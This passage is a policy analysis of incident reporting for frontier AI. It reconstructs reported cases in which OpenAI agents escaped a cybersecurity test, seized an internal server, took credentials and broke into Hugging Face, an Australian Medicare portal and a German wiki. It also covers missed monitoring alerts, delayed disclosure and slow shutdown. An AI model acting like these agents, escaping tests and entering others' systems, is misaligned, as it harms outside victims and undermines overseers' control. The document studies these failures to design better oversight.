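Clayton has spoken about incidents more than anyone who wrote an SRO plan. In an interview on October 17, he made reporting a central priority and said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. He also said that officials handled the visa applications by telling Anthropic to help the affected agencies, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This incident coordination by telephone worked with a company that had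 reported the problem itself.

Hoefer reports that the force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that at its first meeting it asked Michael to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and related work. Since the force was still considering mandatory reporting in mid-October, its instruction to developers apparently had no new law behind it. Clayton and Michael both come from the national security side of government, which gives some weight to Nguyen and colleagues' warning that an AI body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies.

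It is much less clear whether Clayton will let the industry form an SRO. The closest report, which came from unnamed sources before his appointment, is that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards first. On September 30 he told CNBC that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms, and he compared AI with aviation, where he said the country had promoted the industry and safety "at the same time". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports no proposal for an SRO in that interview. The aviation example is less reassuring than he suggested, because Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry in 1996, after a fatal crash had raised doubts about whether one agency should promote both the industry and safety.

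### Congress after the elections

The November 3 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a Democratic majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

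Trump can still veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 House Republicans and up to 11 Senate Republicans. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* predicts that the threat of a veto will stop the most ambitious plans.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It is the bill most closely related to incident response, and would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety. The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend a model, even one in internal use, if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

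According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That would give the industry less of the uniformity that Thomas expected it to want in exchange for binding rules. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by early January, when the current Congress ends.

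Other members of Congress want to give the emergency power to different officials or pause some development. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. According to Crowell & Moring's description, these bills would give the new powers to government officials, and none would create an SRO.

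Cato objects to giving the executive branch broad authority to shut down models, because a president could use it against a company whose models gave answers he disliked. It wants a clear legal threshold and a hearing before a judge. As an example of a threshold, it cites a draft Anthropic gave to lawmakers, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold makes sense for a shutdown order but would be far too high for reporting. The visa applications would not have met it, since they caused no injuries and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

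Meanwhile, House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions. It would use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out what happened and advise Congress. Its members can question a company, but the caucus is poorly suited to receiving confidential technical reports.

Australia has chosen a direct regulator instead. On November 10, after an OpenAI agent entered a government health website, the government announced that it would legislate to require frontier developers to notify it rapidly of incidents, with significant penalties for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not address limits on how the government could use the reported information.

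## Running incident response for frontier AI inside such a body

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the Australian government and an American company. Agents are models that work through a task by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. Investigators and officials have published most of the dates on which people learned of the two intrusions, so we can check whether an incident centre built like the E-ISAC would have warned anyone sooner.

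### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, a large group of AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. Most of them ran on an unreleased model that few OpenAI employees used. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date, 2026 | What people knew and whom they told |
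|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. They rebuilt it and told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw. |
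| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. It told Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible and began to shut the tests down. |
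| July 21 | OpenAI told the public. |

Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For four days, Hugging Face looked for an attacker while OpenAI did not know that its own models were the source.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company says its incident response leaders did not understand in early July what the message board meant. It has since told staff to pause any activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that is easier to claim because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew how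 these agents behaved.

### The Medicare portal

The other intrusion was smaller and took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor.

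Nobody noticed the Medicare incident when it happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of past tests, and by August 12 its security team had documented the incident. In early September, Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

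On September 10 OpenAI emailed a public mailbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives tips about security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, and took the site offline. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on September 19, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on September 24.

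OpenAI took about 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to tell the victim, and the prime minister learned of it nine days after that. OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company should have shared even partial information sooner. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

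### The same events with an E-ISAC

A literal copy of the electricity industry's reporting rule would have covered only one of these cases, because that rule requires utilities to report intrusions into their own protected systems. OpenAI's software server could have been listed as such a system, but the Medicare site belonged to someone else.

A report about the server would have been the most useful. Responders knew on July 5, more than five days before the break-in at Hugging Face, that agents had administrator control of it. The electricity rule would have required a report within an hour. Analysts could then have asked other developers to check their own test environments for the same problem. This would have been worthwhile, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

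But the centre would have had no reason to warn Hugging Face in particular, and no power to stop OpenAI from resuming the tests on July 7. Since OpenAI's own leaders had not grasped the importance of the message board, the report might have described little more than a compromised server that engineers had already rebuilt.

The June 27 alert is a harder case. OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents probing the network during a test of the agents' hacking skills and decided that the test could continue. The electricity rule requires attempted intrusions to be reported by the end of the next day, but it was written for outside intruders and doesn't help staff decide when a model under test has become one. An AI rule would have to make any unauthorized step outside the test environment reportable, even if the agent achieved nothing.

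After July 16, a centre could also have helped by matching Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's records, which neither company could do alone. Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's software server. If Hugging Face had sent that name to a centre, and the centre had passed it to every frontier developer, OpenAI could have recognised its own machine at once instead of on July 20. How many days this would have saved depends on when Hugging Face found the name. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. A centre can match evidence this way only if it accepts reports from non-members.

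In the Medicare case, a one-hour deadline that also covered harm to others would have produced a report around August 12. But OpenAI, like a utility, could have delayed the start of the deadline by saying it was still validating the facts. An AI developer's deadline should instead start at the first reasonable suspicion, with later updates to correct the mistakes that early reports will contain. OpenAI has shown it can report faster. Under its new procedures, it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

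An alert that requires an answer, like NERC's Level 2 alerts, might have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, which no reporting deadline would have done. Once the cause of the Hugging Face attack was known, the centre could have told every developer to search its past tests for similar intrusions and report the results by a fixed date. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran such searches voluntarily. Requiring an answer would have given every developer the same deadline and shown which ones had not searched.

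The centre could also have telephoned a duty officer at the Australian Signals Directorate instead of writing to a mailbox. That would have saved the first day and a half, and probably most of the time it took to reach ministers. Services Australia would still have needed a few days to confirm the flaw.

### What existing law required

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents. The largest developers must also send the office summaries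 of their catastrophic risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

None of this led to a report about the Hugging Face attack. An official from the emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and a California Assembly analysis puts the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The electricity industry's reporting rule also had too high a threshold before 2021.

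OpenAI now wants California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposes that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly fit that description, but the Medicare case might not, because officials described the site's contents as non-sensitive. A simpler rule would make any unauthorized entry into someone else's system reportable, whatever the agent found there.

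*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's is SB 315. A national centre could save developers some work by designing one form that every state accepts, as the Energy Department's form saves work for utilities.

The European Union also requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but a report to a regulator does not by itself inform anyone else. According to Fortune (2026), the AI Act's deadlines are 15 days for serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models and two days for the most severe. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI reported a third incident, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and left thousands of messages there, but would not say when it received the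 report. Outside researchers made the episode public on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed it publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### When the company reporting caused the harm

A utility that calls the E-ISAC is usually the victim of a crime, but in both of these cases OpenAI would have been reporting something its own product did to somebody else. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and an Australian task force is considering whether the Medicare breach was an offence. A firewall between an incident centre and the SRO's enforcement staff would not protect a company from a police investigation or a lawsuit from the victim.

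The law could offer limited protection here, for example by preventing a victim from using the report itself as evidence in court while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. Complete immunity would be hard to defend because it would favor the company that caused the harm over an outsider who never agreed to take part in the test.

The AI centre would have to reverse the E-ISAC's practice of hiding the reporting company's name, because that company would no longer be the one in danger. If the centre hid a developer's name from an organization that the developer's agents had entered, the victim could not ask the developer for the records it needs to find out what the agents took. The victim should get the name immediately, while other developers need only the technical signs and the recommended precautions.

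Near misses should be treated differently. If agents escape from a test but never leave the developer's own network, no outsider has an urgent claim to know, and the developer could easily keep quiet. The compromised server of July 5 seemed to be such a case. Such reports would be the most valuable the centre received, so the firewall and a promise of confidentiality matter most for them.

The number of cases may also be a problem. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day. Over a year, that would come to about $180 million, nearly the whole budget of the $200 million body imagined earlier. A centre could not repeat such a search, so it would have to check samples and depend on the developer for the rest.

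### A dozen members

An E-ISAC bulletin can keep a utility anonymous because the description could fit any of well over a thousand. An alert about "an unreleased model in a cybersecurity test" might fit only three or four frontier developers, whose engineers know one another and often change jobs between them. Removing more detail would protect the company better but make the warning less useful.

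Totals can also reveal which companies reported incidents. Suppose the centre announces that its members reported ten serious incidents in a quarter. A developer that filed seven of those reports knows that its rivals filed the other three. If it has heard that most of its rivals had no serious incidents that quarter, it can probably guess which ones filed them. The public learns the least from the anonymous total because it has none of this inside knowledge.

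When an incident harms outsiders, the centre might as well name the developer publicly after a short delay, perhaps 30 days, because victims often publish anyway. In all three OpenAI cases, the first public account came from someone else: Hugging Face announced its own breach, researchers described the wiki, and Albanese announced the Medicare intrusion. Near misses could stay anonymous for longer, but the centre should warn members that competitors may work out who reported them.

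Competitors may also learn about one another's products. A detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal the model's capabilities and roughly when the developer plans to sell it. The centre's analysts could see this information, but industry governors should not.

### Records worth stealing

The full records of an AI incident can reveal unpatched software flaws, how agents escaped, and what a model can do in an attack. A centre that gathered such records from every developer would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, because one break-in could expose weaknesses across the industry.

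AI models, as well as spies, could misuse the centre's case files. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that the earlier activity had left behind. If the centre used AI models to analyse its cases, it would have to prevent them from reading anything that could serve as instructions for another escape.

The centre would be safer if it collected less. Most records could stay with the developer, where the centre's staff would read them under supervision and take away only what they needed for a warning. Outside investigators have already worked in roughly this way. In August, two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's premises examining how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning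 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found.

The disadvantage is that the developer controls the building, the computers and the search tools. A legal duty to preserve records and a right to copy disputed ones would reduce the risk that evidence disappears. The centre should also have to tell its supervisor about any break-in to its own systems, as FINRA must tell the SEC.

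Some findings will be sensitive enough to classify, and the affected organization may then be the last to learn of them. The law should guarantee in advance that it gets the information it needs to protect its own systems, even if the rest of the case stays secret.

### Stopping a model within hours

On July 11 the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers less than 12 hours after first obtaining its internal credentials. The electricity industry allows until the next day to report attempted intrusions, and on that schedule a report about these agents could have arrived after the damage.

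Even a one-hour deadline leaves little time for an outsider to read the report, understand it and order a stop, so the developer's own staff have to be able to act first. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible model. An SRO could make a similar rule binding, with drills to check that on-call staff can switch a test off. The centre would then matter mainly when a developer refused to stop, and an official would probably have to sign the order.

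The centre could matter just as much when a developer wants to resume testing. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests one day after rebuilding the compromised server, and agents reached the internet again on July 8. A rule could require the developer to explain the cause to the centre, and wait for an answer, before restarting any test that agents have escaped from. The centre would need staff who could answer within a day or two, or developers would have good reason to resent the rule.

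Stopping a model can also take longer than expected. OpenAI began shutting down tests on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had stopped all work on the model family. They later found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. An order to suspend a model would have to cover its copies and any models derived from it, so developers should keep an up-to-date list of where each one runs.

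### Victims in other countries

NERC's territory extends into Canada, but its work concerns a single connected grid. An agent with internet access can reach a system in any country, and the system's owner may not know that an American incident centre exists. Kwon said that OpenAI's staff treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter and looked for a technical counterpart, but found the public mailbox instead.

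A centre could keep a list of duty officers at national cyber agencies and call them as soon as an incident seemed to involve their country. An exercise like NERC's GridEx could test whether the officers answer. These steps take few resources, but a private American body would have trouble doing more. A foreign government may want to question engineers or hold its own investigation, and it will expect to deal with another government.

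A US official supervising the centre might also prefer to delay a warning abroad because it revealed what an American model could do, or because trade talks were at a delicate stage. A fixed deadline for telling foreign victims, perhaps 24 hours from first suspicion, would leave less room for such delays. Australia is preparing its own reporting law, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports such rules there and in other countries. If each country sets its own form and deadline, a developer could spend the first day of an incident on paperwork.

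### Where to put the centre

The centre could be part of the SRO, as the E-ISAC is part of NERC. It could be a separate body alongside the SRO, which is closer to the arrangement in finance. Or a government agency could run it, and the SRO would only write the rule on what developers must report.

| Placement | What it does well | Likely route of capture | Most important safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
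| Inside the SRO, behind a firewall | Can compel answers and knows the members' systems | Staff play down incidents that embarrass the SRO or a large member | The supervisor receives the original reports |
| Separate body | Developers need not fear its enforcement staff | Developers share less after an unwelcome warning | Legal deadlines, and seats for likely victims |
| Government agency | Can contact other governments and order a stop | Officials bury or exploit incidents, or settle them privately with developers | Compulsory publication and outside review |

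An SRO for AI would have a conflict of interest beyond its members' influence. Under most of the proposals, it would help decide whether a model was safe enough to release. If that model later broke into a hospital's computers, a frank report would show that the SRO's own tests had failed. Its staff might prefer, in good faith, to blame the hospital's poor security.

The supervisor should therefore receive each report of outside harm when the centre does, in the developer's own words and with the time of filing. This would give it more than the anonymous summaries that FERC gets. Developers would be only slightly less candid as a result, because an incident with an outside victim already exposes them to the police and the courts. For near misses, the supervisor could inspect any report at the centre but not use it to punish the company that sent it. This would still let the supervisor check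 whether the centre had quietly labelled serious cases as minor.

A separate centre would have no tests of its own to defend, and developers would not fear that its analysts might talk to enforcement staff. But that fear probably explains less of an AI developer's reluctance to report than a utility's, because the developer would face lawsuits and bad publicity wherever the centre was. The separate centre would also lack the SRO's power to demand records. Compulsory funding would stop a developer from withdrawing its money, but the developer could still send shorter and vaguer reports after a warning had hurt its sales.

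Deadlines enforced by the SRO or its supervisor would secure at least the basic facts, and committee seats for likely victims would help with the rest. A committee of AI developers, unlike the E-ISAC's committee of utilities, would consist mostly of companies that benefit when a warning is late or mild. Hosting companies, maintainers of widely used free software, hospitals and public agencies would push for earlier, stronger warnings. They should help set the criteria for warnings and review closed cases, but should not see open ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run cloud services that are likely targets, but they should not fill these seats because they also build frontier models or invest in companies that do.

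Government would be the natural body to contact foreign ministries or order a stop, and it can handle classified findings, but it would struggle to hire the analysts. A president could also use an agency politically, by publicising one company's incidents and overlooking another's.

Officials can also have more ordinary reasons for silence. In September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia told a minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement". His team was still checking its records, which was a respectable reason to wait. But an agency that failed to notice a break-in also has a reason to keep it quiet. A publication date fixed by law, which the agency and the developer could not agree to extend, would protect against both kinds of motive.

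California's system already resembles the government option, except that the legislature wrote the reporting threshold. An SRO could probably correct a bad threshold faster than a legislature. But its members would want to keep the threshold high, so the supervisor would need the power to order a lower one, as FERC did for utilities in 2018.

It may be best to divide the work between the SRO's centre and a government duty office. A developer would file one report, which would go to both at the same time. The duty office would contact foreign governments and sign any order to stop. The centre would analyse the evidence, warn other developers and handle the confidential near-miss reports, where the firewall is most useful. The developer would notify victims directly, and the centre would check that it had done so. This would cost more than a single office, and in the first hours the two might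 give conflicting advice unless the law made one of them responsible for each task.

### Statistics and outside reviews

Wherever the centre is housed, it should publish every quarter, for each developer, how many incidents harmed outsiders, how long each took to discover, how long the developer then took to tell the victim, and who noticed first. For the Medicare breach, it would report that OpenAI noticed first, after 54 days, and took another 29 days to tell the victim. A developer that reports no incidents may be careful or may not be looking, so the centre should also publish how much of its testing each developer had searched for incidents.

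OpenAI has begun to set its own timetable for disclosing incidents. According to a news report that Australian officials discussed in September, it would disclose some incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. A company can abandon a voluntary timetable when it becomes inconvenient, but this one is a reasonable starting point for an SRO rule.

Serious incidents also need an investigation by someone who did not cause them, test the model beforehand or run the response. The METR and Redwood investigation is the nearest example so far. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Two weeks later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. Both could be right, because a company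 can limit the scope of an investigation without censoring its results.

METR wants investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder, it says they should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. It also suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts quickly. Under an SRO, the supervisor could choose the investigators and the levy could fund them, so the developer would not select them or set the limits of their investigation.

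The review should start automatically, because anyone who could decide whether to order it would come under pressure not to. There could not be a review after every unauthorized entry, since OpenAI's agents alone affected more than 100 organizations. Two workable triggers might be an agent gaining control of another organization's systems, or a developer taking more than a week to tell a victim. The attack on Hugging Face would have met the first trigger, and the Medicare breach at least the second.
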